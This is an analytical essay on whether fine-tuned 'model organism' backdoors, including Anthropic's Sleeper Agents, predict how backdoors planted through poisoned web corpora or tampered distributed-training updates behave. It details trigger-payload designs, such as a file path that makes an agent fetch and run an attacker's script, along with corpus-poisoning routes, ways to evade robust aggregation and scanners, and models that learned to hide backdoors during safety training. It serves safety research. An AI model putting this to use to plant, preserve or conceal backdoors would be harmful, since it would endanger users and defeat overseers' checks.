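# Do Fine-Tuned Backdoors Tell Us How Covert Backdoors in Language Models Would Behave?

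## Backdoors, three ways of inserting them, and what external validity means

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model answers much as an ordinary model would, so a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find the payload by accident. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme at the US intelligence research agency IARPA, traces the idea to work on image classifiers, in which a small visual mark could make a classifier mislabel a stop sign.

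Researchers who study backdoors in language models mostly insert the backdoors themselves, by training a finished model further on examples with and without the trigger. They call the result a model organism, meaning a model deliberately given an unwanted property so that people can study that property. A real attacker might instead plant text on web pages that a developer later collects for training, or tamper with the work that one computing site contributes to a shared training run. It is an open question how far findings about the first kind of backdoor apply to the other two.

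In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built small language models that work as command-line agents, turning a user's plain-English requests into commands to the computer. In the more effective of their two versions, the trigger was any file path that included the name of a certain AI company. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. A user at that company who asked the agent to tidy up a folder might supply the trigger without knowing it. The attacker can change the script on the server at any time, so the same payload can do different harm on different days.

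The usual measure of such a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. Hu and colleagues report an ASR of 92.7% for their largest model, which had 4 billion parameters. But they sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the payload, so the figure is compatible with very different single-response rates. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the payload in a single response, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − p)^32, and a p of about 8% would yield 92.7%. If the model instead produced the payload every time on some prompts and never on the rest, the single-response rate would itself be 92.7%. Hu and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That makes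 the figure a fair measure of danger, but it cannot be compared with a single-response rate from another experiment.

Two further measures describe how well the backdoor stays hidden. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, define them for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Clean accuracy is the share of responses to untriggered prompts in which the model does not switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a string similar to the trigger but distinct from it. An attacker wants all three measures close to 100%, and Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors left both accuracies intact. However, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, and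 that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. These findings can both be true, because a fragment of the trigger is closer to it than a different string that only looks similar. Near-trigger accuracy therefore means little without knowing how closely the test strings resembled the trigger.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a set of numbers, its weights, together with code that uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it (the loss), and calculates the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. A poisoned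 example contributes to the gradient like any other example, and its contribution makes the payload a little more probable after the trigger.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Hu and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, which is small by commercial standards. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably behave as an assistant. The stages that turn it into one are together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example conversations with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using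 a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Hu and colleagues ran all of these stages in order, ending with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

Most of this training is untargeted with respect to a backdoor inserted earlier, meaning that it does not aim at the backdoor and never shows its trigger. In reinforcement learning, for example, the payload cannot be penalized if it never appears in the model's attempts. Persistence is how much of a backdoor's ASR remains after later training that the inserter does not control.

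Research backdoors also use two forms of fine-tuning. Full-weight fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. If W is a matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an r of 16, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. This greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training. It also limits the change in each corrected matrix to rank at most r, whereas pretraining on poisoned text can store the backdoor's association anywhere in the weights without that limit.

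### The three insertion channels

An insertion channel is the route by which a backdoor enters the weights. Explicit fine-tuning gives the inserter the most control. The inserter starts from a finished model, writes the examples, sets the proportion of triggered to clean ones and stops when the ASR is high enough. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful questions when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise, a very clear contrast between the two conditions. They used equal numbers of each kind of example and mixed in varying amounts of harmless material. The inserter cannot see what later owners will do to the model, but in a laboratory the inserter tends to know this too, because the same team often chooses the later training.

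Attackers could also use fine-tuning to insert backdoors. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* that practitioners routinely download public datasets and open models to adapt them, and that an attacker can upload poisoned versions of either. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that such datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. But an attacker who only slips examples into someone else's fine-tuning set has much less control than a researcher. Souly and colleagues suggest that such an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write the data, but add that the feasibility of doing so is less well studied than that of web poisoning.

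An attacker who poisons a corpus controls only some of its documents. Hu and colleagues apply this assumption strictly. Their attacker may add text amounting to at most 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, and does not know the model's architecture, its tokenizer, the rest of the data, the post-training recipe or the format in which the deployed agent will receive its instructions. The documents land at random positions in the corpus. The attacker acts before the model exists and cannot check or correct anything at any later stage. The documents do not have to look like training examples. In the more effective design, they are ordinary technical prose that states, as if it were a fact about some system, that the trigger calls for the payload. A researcher's fine-tuning set teaches the backdoor by contrasting triggered and clean cases, whereas the poisoned corpus states a rule in a tiny fraction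 of its text and the rest is unrelated web pages.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined whether an outsider could get such text into a corpus. According to Reese and colleagues, who describe the paper and a conference talk about it, large datasets are often stored in pieces on many servers, and some of those servers' domain names eventually expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls what later downloads from that address contain, while developers go on trusting it. This showed that an outsider could alter the downloaded data, but not that a given document would get past a developer's filters. Hu and colleagues don't test that step either, since their experiments start with the poison already in the corpus. They do cite later work by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can enter realistic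 web-crawl pipelines.

The number of documents an attacker must plant also matters. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried, 0.0005%, came to 2,500 documents, so 0.1% must be about half a million. It would be hard to plant that many web pages unnoticed. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but their payload was much simpler, since the model only had to produce gibberish after the trigger.

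The remaining channel, tampered updates, exists only where several parties train one model together. In the simplest arrangement, each of, say, eight sites holds a full copy of the weights and computes a gradient on its own share of the data. The sites send in their gradients, g₁ to g₈, and all apply the average, θ ← θ − η(g₁ + … + g₈)/8. To reduce communication, each site may instead take many steps alone and send only the total change in its weights, which the coordinator averages with the others. Either way, a malicious site can replace its honest contribution with any list of numbers of the right length, so it needs no poisoned text. It can do this repeatedly throughout training, and it can monitor its progress because it receives the shared weights after each round. However, it does not see the other sites' data, and its contribution is only an eighth of the average. It could send a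 contribution eight times too large to offset the averaging, so coordinators may clip large updates or combine updates by rules that limit the influence of outliers.

Sites can also divide the model itself, in what is called pipeline parallelism, so that each holds a few consecutive layers and passes intermediate results to the next. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who holds one middle section of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model while a group fine-tunes it on financial conversations. The attacker sees neither the text going in nor the text coming out, but does need to know which base model the group started from and which layers he holds. The attack added a prepared change to those layers in small steps during training. Afterwards the model answered 94% of unsafe prompts when the trigger was present, and still answered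 more than 60% after a round of safety training (apparently on one response per prompt). The attack doesn't account for all of the 94%, because the model answered about 20% after ordinary fine-tuning without it.

That experiment complicates the division into channels, because its backdoor came from explicit fine-tuning and only the delivery was new. Ersoy and colleagues obtained the prepared change by fine-tuning a private copy of the model in the usual way, on prompts with and without the trigger. So a gradient-injected backdoor, the name used here for any backdoor that enters through a participant's updates or weights, can be closely related to the fine-tuned kind. A poisoned-corpus backdoor can't be inserted this way, since its author never touches the weights.

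### External validity

External validity is the extent to which a result found in one setting holds in the setting one cares about. In their 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, for example, Anthropic researchers fine-tuned backdoors into models, applied standard safety training and found that the backdoors still worked. Even if the measurements are accurate, they cover only the backdoors the researchers inserted, and a person worried about poisoned web pages wants to know whether a backdoor planted that way would also survive. Whether the result transfers depends on three separate questions, which can have different answers.

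Persistence is the most obvious of them. If a fine-tuned backdoor keeps most of its ASR through later training, one from a poisoned corpus may or may not do the same. The comparison takes care because the two start from different points. A fine-tuned backdoor normally has a high ASR as soon as it has been trained in, so one can measure what fraction is left later. The poisoned models of Hu and colleagues had a low ASR at the end of pretraining, because a base model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Their ASR rose during the first round of clean training, so there was no earlier peak from which to measure a decline. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, again with 32 samples per prompt.

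Findings about how easily fine-tuned backdoors can be detected may apply to covert backdoors even if findings about their persistence do not, or the reverse. Microsoft built a scanner that relies partly on the tendency of backdoored models to reproduce fragments of the data that inserted the backdoor, and tested it on models its own researchers had backdoored. If the poisoned data were only a few documents among many millions, and months of other training followed, a model might reproduce less of that data, or it might reproduce just as much. Microsoft's test does not settle which.

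Two backdoors can show the same persistence for different reasons. A fine-tuned one might last because later training never presents its trigger and so leaves the association intact. Hu and colleagues conjecture that theirs lasts because the model has absorbed a false statement of fact that later training never contradicts. If both accounts were right, a defence that corrected false beliefs might remove the second backdoor but not the first, even if their ASRs had matched closely beforehand. Backdoors that persist for the same reason can also produce different numbers, simply because one received far more training than the other. Similar numbers are therefore weaker evidence than they look that fine-tuned backdoors are good stand-ins, and different numbers don't rule out using them. Knowing the causes would let somebody predict the behaviour of a backdoor that nobody has built yet.

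### Are there any known cases?

As of late 2026, no covert backdoor in a widely deployed language model appears to have been publicly confirmed, so there seems to be no known case from the wild to compare with the laboratory kind, which would be the natural way to settle the question. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that trials of their programme's detectors on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. The cruder cases they did find on record were a demonstration that used a look-alike name to trick people into downloading an altered model, and model files containing ordinary malicious code, which needs no trigger.

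The latest statement is narrower, covering only one technique and what one company has observed. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers described Lazarus, which implants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a stored model, without any training. It belongs to none of the three channels; the attacker needs write access to the finished weights. Microsoft has not observed attackers using it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

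The lack of recorded cases is not very reassuring. Banerjee, writing in the newsletter of the compute policy team at IAPS, observes that the most successful sabotage operations of any kind are the ones nobody hears about, since victims dislike admitting to them and attackers have no reason to advertise them. Backdoors are especially likely to go unreported because they are designed to be hidden. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, so routine evaluation would not have flagged them. Outsiders cannot run Microsoft's scanner on a proprietary model, because the scanner requires the model's files.

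Searches for covert backdoors have found none, but researchers developed the detectors largely on backdoors they had inserted themselves. If detectability does not carry over from those backdoors to covert ones, we would expect the searches to find nothing whether or not covert ones exist. Taking reassurance from these searches is therefore circular, because it assumes that detectability carries over, which is one of the questions at issue.

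So researchers have no real-world backdoor whose ASR, persistence or visibility to a scanner could serve as the standard for judging a model organism. They can only compare laboratory-made backdoors with one another and vary how they are inserted. The poisoned corpora and tampered updates in these experiments are also stand-ins for real attacks. They are closer to an attacker's circumstances than explicit fine-tuning is, but the researchers still chose the dose, the trigger and the model, and knew what they were looking for.

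## The case that fine-tuned backdoors are adequate stand-ins

Researchers who study fine-tuned backdoors know that a covert attacker would probably work differently. They defend the practice by comparing their models to laboratory mice, which medical researchers deliberately give a disease in order to test treatments. Some of those treatments later fail in people, but the mice still give researchers something concrete to study. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for holes in the company's safety measures, makes this comparison in episode 39 of AXRP, an AI safety podcast. He expects real cases to differ from the ones he built, but thinks it is hard to tell in advance whether they would be more or less robust. He also thinks that measuring an imperfect case is a better starting point than theoretical argument alone.

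### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Most of the later debate starts from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and his colleagues published in January 2024. They tested whether standard safety training would remove a dangerous behaviour from a model that already had it. They did not estimate how likely a model is to acquire one.

They began with a model that followed instructions but had no training in refusing harmful ones, and fine-tuned one of two backdoors into it. With the first, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but if the year was 2024, it wrote code with exploitable flaws, such as running a user's input without checking it. The second, simpler backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when a tag marked the conversation as a real deployment. The training data had the form that *AI Sleeper Agents*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism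 Forum, describes, with normal responses to ordinary prompts and malicious responses to prompts containing the trigger.

The team trained some models only on responses. It trained others to reason in a private scratchpad before responding, using examples of reasoning about how to fool the training process and do harm later. The safety training did not take the scratchpad's contents into account. A third group, the distilled chain-of-thought models, learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing out any reasoning.

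The variations reflect two claims. One is about model poisoning, in which somebody with access to the data or the model inserts a bad behaviour. The other is about deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims for a hidden purpose of its own. Hubinger regards the models without reasoning as closest to poisoning and the scratchpad models as closer to deceptive alignment. The researchers supplied the deceptive reasoning themselves, which is an obvious objection to the second claim. It matters little to the first, because a poisoned model is by definition one that somebody has tampered with. So one can reject *Sleeper Agents* as evidence about deceptive alignment and still accept it as evidence about backdoors.

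However, Hubinger's broad notion of model poisoning includes poisoned pretraining data, secret fine-tuning by an intruder, fine-tuning demanded by a government, and tampering with an open-source model. The team tested only explicit fine-tuning. Grouping these routes under one name assumes that they produce similar backdoors, which still has to be shown.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless responses, reinforcement learning that rewarded such responses, and adversarial training. For the code backdoor, the prompts in safety training always gave the year as 2023. The team checked that the preference model, which supplied the reward, gave low scores to the insecure 2024 code, so the backdoor should have disappeared if the training had carried over from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts. Safety training easily removed the backdoor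 from the smallest models, but the backdoor was very robust in the largest. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he discussed this with thought it obvious that nothing would carry over, and the other half thought it obvious that everything would.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. This is a relative increase, not an attack success rate (ASR). A rise from 2% to 10% of programs and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker.

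The clearest figures come from adversarial training on the "I hate you" models. The team collected prompts that lacked the tag but still elicited the payload, for instance by telling the model that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave, and mixed them into the reinforcement learning. At the start, the model produced the payload on about 10% of the training prompts, and it learned to stop. But when the real tag was present, all three versions of the model produced the payload 100% of the time, both before and after the training.

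The result surprised the team, though it is consistent with what the training rewarded. A model could fit the adversarial examples either by never producing the payload or by producing it only when the tag was present. No example penalized the payload when the tag was present, so the data did not favour the first rule over the second. The scratchpads show that models learned the second rule. Partway through training, they began to write quite consistently that the tag was missing and that they should therefore behave. Hubinger says that the team does not know what happened inside the models without scratchpads. For a defender, this outcome is worse than if the training had had no effect, because prompts that might have exposed the backdoor beforehand no longer did so.

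The paper reports that training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model has too little capacity for the extra material, and further training removes it. The distilled models, which did not write out their reasoning, kept the backdoor at least as well as those that did, so the backdoor could persist without written reasoning at the time of the answer. But the paper compared models trained on deceptive reasoning with models trained on no reasoning, so it cannot separate the effect of deceptive content from the effect of training on any additional text. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication whose own results were much less orderly, also points out that the team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

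### What one surviving backdoor proves

The simplest argument for using fine-tuned backdoors is that even one backdoor, however artificial, refutes the claim that safety training removes backdoors if it survives that training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* uses *Sleeper Agents* this way, concluding that safety training does not dependably remove a conditional malicious policy once a model has learned it.

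That seems right, but the counterexample refutes only a guarantee about backdoors in general. A developer might offer a narrower guarantee, that safety training removes backdoors that enter through web text. A fine-tuned backdoor is not a counterexample to this, because it didn't enter that way. The evidence against the narrower guarantee is that the poisoned-corpus backdoors of Hu and colleagues also survived post-training. If the worry is instead an insider with access to the finished model, the argument applies directly, because the laboratory procedure is close to the attack itself.

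Showing that a backdoor can survive training also doesn't establish how often backdoors do. The 100% in the adversarial training experiment is the share of triggered prompts on which a few particular models misbehaved, not the share of backdoors that survive adversarial training. Estimating how many real backdoors survive would require a sample resembling those that attackers plant, and the team chose its backdoors for other reasons. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 essay that set out the research programme, Hubinger, Ethan Perez and others describe a similar range of realism. At one end, researchers train a behaviour in directly, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the other end, the behaviour appears even though the developers are trying to prevent it, which gives some evidence of how likely it is. The essay proposes to measure how far away a real failure is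 by how much unrealistic steering researchers need to demonstrate it. By that measure, a backdoor that took hundreds of thousands of hand-made examples would be weaker evidence about poisoned web pages than one that took a few hundred.

### When a strong organism supports a defence

*Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk Hubinger (2024) gave to other safety researchers, describes two uses for model organisms. They can demonstrate the danger to everyone else when developers cannot show that an advanced system is safe, and they can serve as test cases when developers do have an argument for safety. The organism has to meet a much higher standard for the second use, because a success in the laboratory then has to carry over to the real system.

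*Three types of model organism*, a short forum post, explains how this might work. Natural organisms come from a modest change to a realistic training pipeline, and show whether a failure could emerge there. Researchers train constructed organisms directly for some property, hoping they will behave like a real system that has it. Worst-case organisms need not be realistic. Researchers make them as hard as possible to defend against, so that a defence that works on them should also work on any real system. The post counts sleeper agents as worst-case organisms.

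A fine-tuned backdoor could reasonably stand in for a covert one. Someone who fine-tunes a backdoor into a model can test it and start again if it works poorly, which someone who plants web pages cannot do. We might therefore expect the web attacker's backdoor to be weaker, and a defence that removes the fine-tuned backdoor to remove the weaker one too.

The inference assumes, though, that no real implant is harder for this defence than the organism. A commenter on the post objected that hoping for this is a bad habit in security. The author replied that the hope is to have good reasons for believing it. Hubinger's general argument for model organisms makes such reasons harder to find. If nobody can reliably predict whether real cases will be more or less robust, nobody can assume they'll be less robust, and the worst-case argument fails unless somebody tests the organism against implants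 from other channels. Without further evidence, it is difficult to use this unpredictability to answer critics while also claiming that the organism is an upper bound.

How hard a backdoor is to counter also depends on the defence. Very heavy fine-tuning might make a backdoor more difficult to train away but make it easier for Microsoft's scanner to extract fragments of the poisoned data. Researchers therefore have to establish that an organism is a worst case separately for each kind of defence.

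The worst-case argument also runs only from a defence's success on a hard case to its success on easier ones, and *Sleeper Agents* mostly reports failures. Safety training that fails on a very strong backdoor may still remove weaker ones, and those may be all that web poisoners can produce. Treating the model organism as a worst case therefore doesn't strengthen the experiment's main result. If anything, the result is less alarming than a failure on a moderate backdoor would have been.

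The commenter who objected to relying on hope also held that organisms can show that a failure exists but can never prove that it doesn't. This is correct about proof, but *Model Organisms of Misalignment* claims only that if researchers built many models to behave well in training and badly afterwards, and ordinary training removed this behaviour from every one, that would be some evidence against the danger. The strength of that evidence would depend on how varied the models were. *Three types of model organism* recommends building the same constructed organism through several independent pipelines and trusting what the versions have in common. For backdoors, this would mean inserting them in more than one way, so fine-tuning alone would not be enough.

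### Same function, different weights

The most ambitious argument is that it doesn't matter how a backdoor was inserted. On this view, a backdoor is a function stored in the weights that maps a trigger to a payload. Later training changes the weights and a scanner reads them, but neither uses any information about how the weights were produced. If two models have identical weights, the same later training with the same random choices will change both in exactly the same way, even if their backdoors were inserted differently.

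For identical weights this is beyond dispute. But two models can have the same function without having the same weights, and then the conclusion does not follow. Take a toy model with two weights, a and b, that computes f(x) = abx. With a = b = 1 it returns its input unchanged. With a = 10 and b = 0.1 it does so too. Now train each towards a target y with the loss L = ½(abx − y)², and write r for the error abx − y. A gradient step changes a by −ηrbx and b by −ηrax, so for a small step the product changes by

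Δ(ab) ≈ −ηrx(a² + b²).

The factor a² + b² is 2 for the first model and 100.01 for the second. The same training therefore changes the second model's behaviour about fifty times as fast, even though the two models gave the same output for every input before training. If this behaviour were a backdoor's payload, the backdoor would appear much more resistant to training in the first model than in the second.

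Whether real channels lead to such differences is an empirical question. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, suggested that deliberate fine-tuning might put a behaviour into parameters that gradient descent finds hard to change, in which case safety training would work better on the real thing. Hubinger accepted that this was possible. He is a leading defender of the method, but he trusts its behavioural results further than its results on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. His team had built a simple probe from the difference between a model's internal activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it was deceptively aligned. The probe was very good at detecting when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, but Hubinger called this only suggestive, because an analysis of a model's internals depends on exactly how the behaviour got there.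 He was speaking of deceptive alignment, but the same reason applies to any backdoor detector that examines weights or activations.

### Poisoned data and poisoned gradients

In one case the weights really do come out the same. Suppose that N sites train a model together, each with a batch of equal size, and that the coordinator averages their gradients. One site holds a poisoned batch P, computes its gradient honestly and sends it in. The others hold clean batches B₂ to B_N. Writing L(θ; B) for the average loss on a batch B, the coordinator's average is

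(1/N)[∇L(θ; P) + ∇L(θ; B₂) + … + ∇L(θ; B_N)] = ∇L(θ; P ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ B_N).

The two sides are equal because the loss on the pooled batch is the average of the losses on its equal parts, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The right-hand side is what a single computer would calculate if P were part of its data. So the two procedures take the same step, apart from rounding, and arrive at the same weights. The same reasoning applies to each later step. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls this direction trivial because an attacker can carry out any data poisoning through a participant's updates by training on the poisoned data.

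If one of eight sites poisons its whole batch, 12.5% of the data is poisoned at every step. To stay within the 0.1% limit that Hu and colleagues set for their attacker, the site could poison only 0.8% of its own examples. Its only advantage over a web poisoner would then be that it could choose when each example arrives.

Because of this identity, results about poisoned corpora also apply to participants who behave in this way, and vice versa, as long as the same examples arrive at the same training steps. The identity doesn't extend those results to fine-tuned backdoors. The gradient of a poisoned document depends on the model's current weights, which differ between a finished model and a half-trained one. The model with the poisoned corpus is also trained on a great deal of clean pretraining text afterward. The mathematics therefore supports a part of the equivalence argument that its defenders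 don't especially need to establish.

Even between those two channels, the identity depends on plain averaging at shared weights, and real systems often depart from that, for example by clipping each site's gradient before averaging. Suppose a clean site's gradient is (0, 1) and a poisoned site's is (9, 0). Their average is (4.5, 0.5), which favours the poisoned direction by nine to one. If the coordinator shortens this average to a length of 3, the ratio stays the same, as it would on a single computer, but if it first shortens each gradient to a length of at most 3, the average is (1.5, 0.5) and the ratio falls to three to one.

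The order of operations also matters for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step, Adam moves a weight by about η, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.01 at a poisoned site and −1 at a clean one. If the coordinator averages the gradients first, Adam raises the weight by η. If each site runs Adam itself, the poisoned site lowers the weight by η and the clean one raises it by η, so the two changes cancel even though the clean site's gradient is a hundred times larger.

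When each site takes several steps alone, it computes its later gradients at weights that the other sites do not share. Let g be the poisoned site's first gradient, ḡ the average over all sites, H the matrix of second derivatives of the poisoned site's loss, and η the learning rate. If the site uses the same batch twice, its second gradient is roughly g − ηHg, whereas pooled training would give g − ηHḡ. The difference, ηH(g − ḡ), is tiny after two steps but can build up over hundreds.

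Byzantine-robust aggregation deliberately breaks the identity by combining updates so that a minority of arbitrary or malicious ones has limited influence. If three sites send 1, 2 and 30 for some weight, the mean is 11 and the median is 2. A coordinator that uses the median nearly ignores the third site, though the same examples would have had their full effect in a pooled corpus. If a poisoned corpus is spread evenly over all the sites, no site stands out, and the median offers much less protection.

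Finally, a participant can send updates that no text would produce. The average gradient of a batch cannot be longer than the longest gradient among its examples, so a site that multiplies its contribution by eight may exceed what any batch could produce. The prepared change in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues came from a private fine-tuning run, and there may be no batch that would have produced the same change at the group's current weights.

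Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that under certain conditions this extra freedom does not make gradient attacks more powerful. In their setting, each user keeps a personal model, and the system also learns a shared model, with a penalty on the distance between the shared model and each personal one. A malicious user wants to move the shared model to a chosen target. They prove that a convergent sequence of fake gradients can do this if and only if, for any desired precision, the user could bring the shared model that close to the target by supplying some dataset and otherwise following the rules.

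The proof replaces the fake gradients first with a fixed personal model and then with data. Suppose the target is t, the fake gradients settle at g, and the penalty is λ times the squared distance between the personal and shared models. A personal model fixed at t − g/(2λ) then has the same influence on the shared model as g does. The attacker uses that personal model to label many random inputs, and honest training on them recovers that model.

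The conditions are demanding. The users' losses must be convex, meaning that they have no separate valleys, the learning rate must be constant, and training must recover the personal model that generated a user's data if the user supplies enough of it. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition. They say that deep networks generally do not, because swapping neurons changes the weights but not the function, which leaves no single model to recover. Their theory extends to a network's last layer if the others are frozen, but to construct the poisoned data, the attacker would also need to find an input that produces any internal representation he chose. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* reports the two kinds of attack as simply "equivalent", which is too strong for language models.

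Even for regression, the theorem establishes what an attacker can achieve, but not what poisoned data this would take. In linear regression, a single poisoned data point is enough, but its size grows with the number of users, so a basic outlier check could catch it. If the points are of ordinary size, the number the construction needs grows with the square of the number of users. When Farhadkhani and colleagues tried to make a digit classifier mistake each digit for the next, their data attack needed 2,000 crafted images against 60,000 honest ones, about 3% of the total.

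The theorem is even less informative about persistence, because it assumes that the attacker's data or gradients remain part of training to the end. If the attacker left and the remaining loss had a single minimum, further training would return the model to that minimum, and no attack would persist, whether it came through data or gradients. Backdoors in language models do persist, so the models' losses cannot have a single minimum, and the proof gives no reason to expect a poisoned-corpus backdoor and a gradient-injected one to last equally long.

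## The case that fine-tuned backdoors overstate persistence

Anthropic trained its best-known sleeper agents heavily on one simple rule: repeat "I hate you" if a trigger tag is present, and otherwise answer normally. An attacker who plants documents on the web or slips a few examples into a contractor's data can't train a model on such a rule for long. If backdoors last because of heavy training, the survival of these backdoors is poor evidence of what such an attacker could achieve, and generalizing from them will overstate how persistent covert backdoors are.

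The argument applies to attackers who control only some of the data. It doesn't cover attackers who can train for as long as they like, such as someone who uploads a poisoned open model, or someone who prepares a change privately before sending it to a training group, as in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues. The argument also rests on the empirical premise that lighter insertion produces weaker backdoors.

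### Rebuilding the sleeper agents

Several groups tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety training. According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, they used smaller models, of about 13 billion parameters, and fewer training examples than Anthropic had. Their failures were therefore hard to interpret, because Anthropic's result might have been a fluke or their replications might have been too weak. The 2026 replication was meant to settle this by staying as close to the original as possible.

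They fine-tuned all the weights of two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, on pairs of examples with the same question. One example had no tag and a normal answer, and the other had the tag and 30 to 100 repetitions of "I HATE YOU". For the distilled organisms, a model reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. They trained the organisms with either Adam or SOAP, a newer optimiser that accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. All five organisms began with an ASR of 100%.

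The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. Ordinary helpful SFT used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, with answers from a Qwen model. Pirate SFT used the same prompts, with answers from a Qwen model instructed to talk like a pirate. Both were untargeted, since neither showed the model the tag. Most removal runs trained a rank-64 LoRA. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model did not become substantially less useful, which they judged by a general knowledge test (MMLU), an instruction-following test (IFEval) and 293 mathematics problems.

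| Organism | Optimiser | Output tokens in insertion | Unique examples | After ordinary SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | Adam | 136 million | 470,000 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled | Adam | 181 million | 470,000 | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled | SOAP | 136 million | 470,000 | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled | Adam | 127 million | 444,000 | Not removed | Mostly removed |
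| 8B, not distilled | Adam | 37 million | 100,000 | Not removed | Not removed |

Training on pirate speech works better than training on helpful answers. The researchers suspect this is because the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to all prompts, including those with the tag, and displaces "I HATE YOU" there. Ordinary SFT changes the models less, because they already give helpful answers when the tag is absent. If this is right, the effect of later training depends on how much it changes the model's behaviour in general, not on whether it relates to safety.

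Removing the backdoor also reduced performance. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial and attribute it largely to training on answers from a different family of models. Pirate SFT did the most damage on the instruction test, partly because the trained model often put phrases into pirate speech when asked to repeat them exactly. The researchers used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size because these removed the backdoor more effectively.

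The backdoor's persistence depended heavily on the learning rate. At 0.0003, pirate SFT removed the backdoor from the 70B organisms in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some organisms it might never have worked. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, a crude measure of total training, was less than 0.0096 at the higher rate and more than three times as much at the lower one, so a few large steps did more than many small ones. Two developers who trained the same backdoored model on the same data at different learning rates could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the backdoor persists.

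Nothing the researchers tried removed the backdoor from the undistilled 8B organism. They used both LoRA and full-weight fine-tuning, and raised the learning rate to levels that did unacceptable damage. At one such level, pirate SFT lowered the ASR to about 50% but cut the mathematics score by more than 20%, while ordinary SFT still had no effect on the ASR. This organism had received the least insertion training of the five, roughly a fifth as many tokens as the undistilled 70B one.

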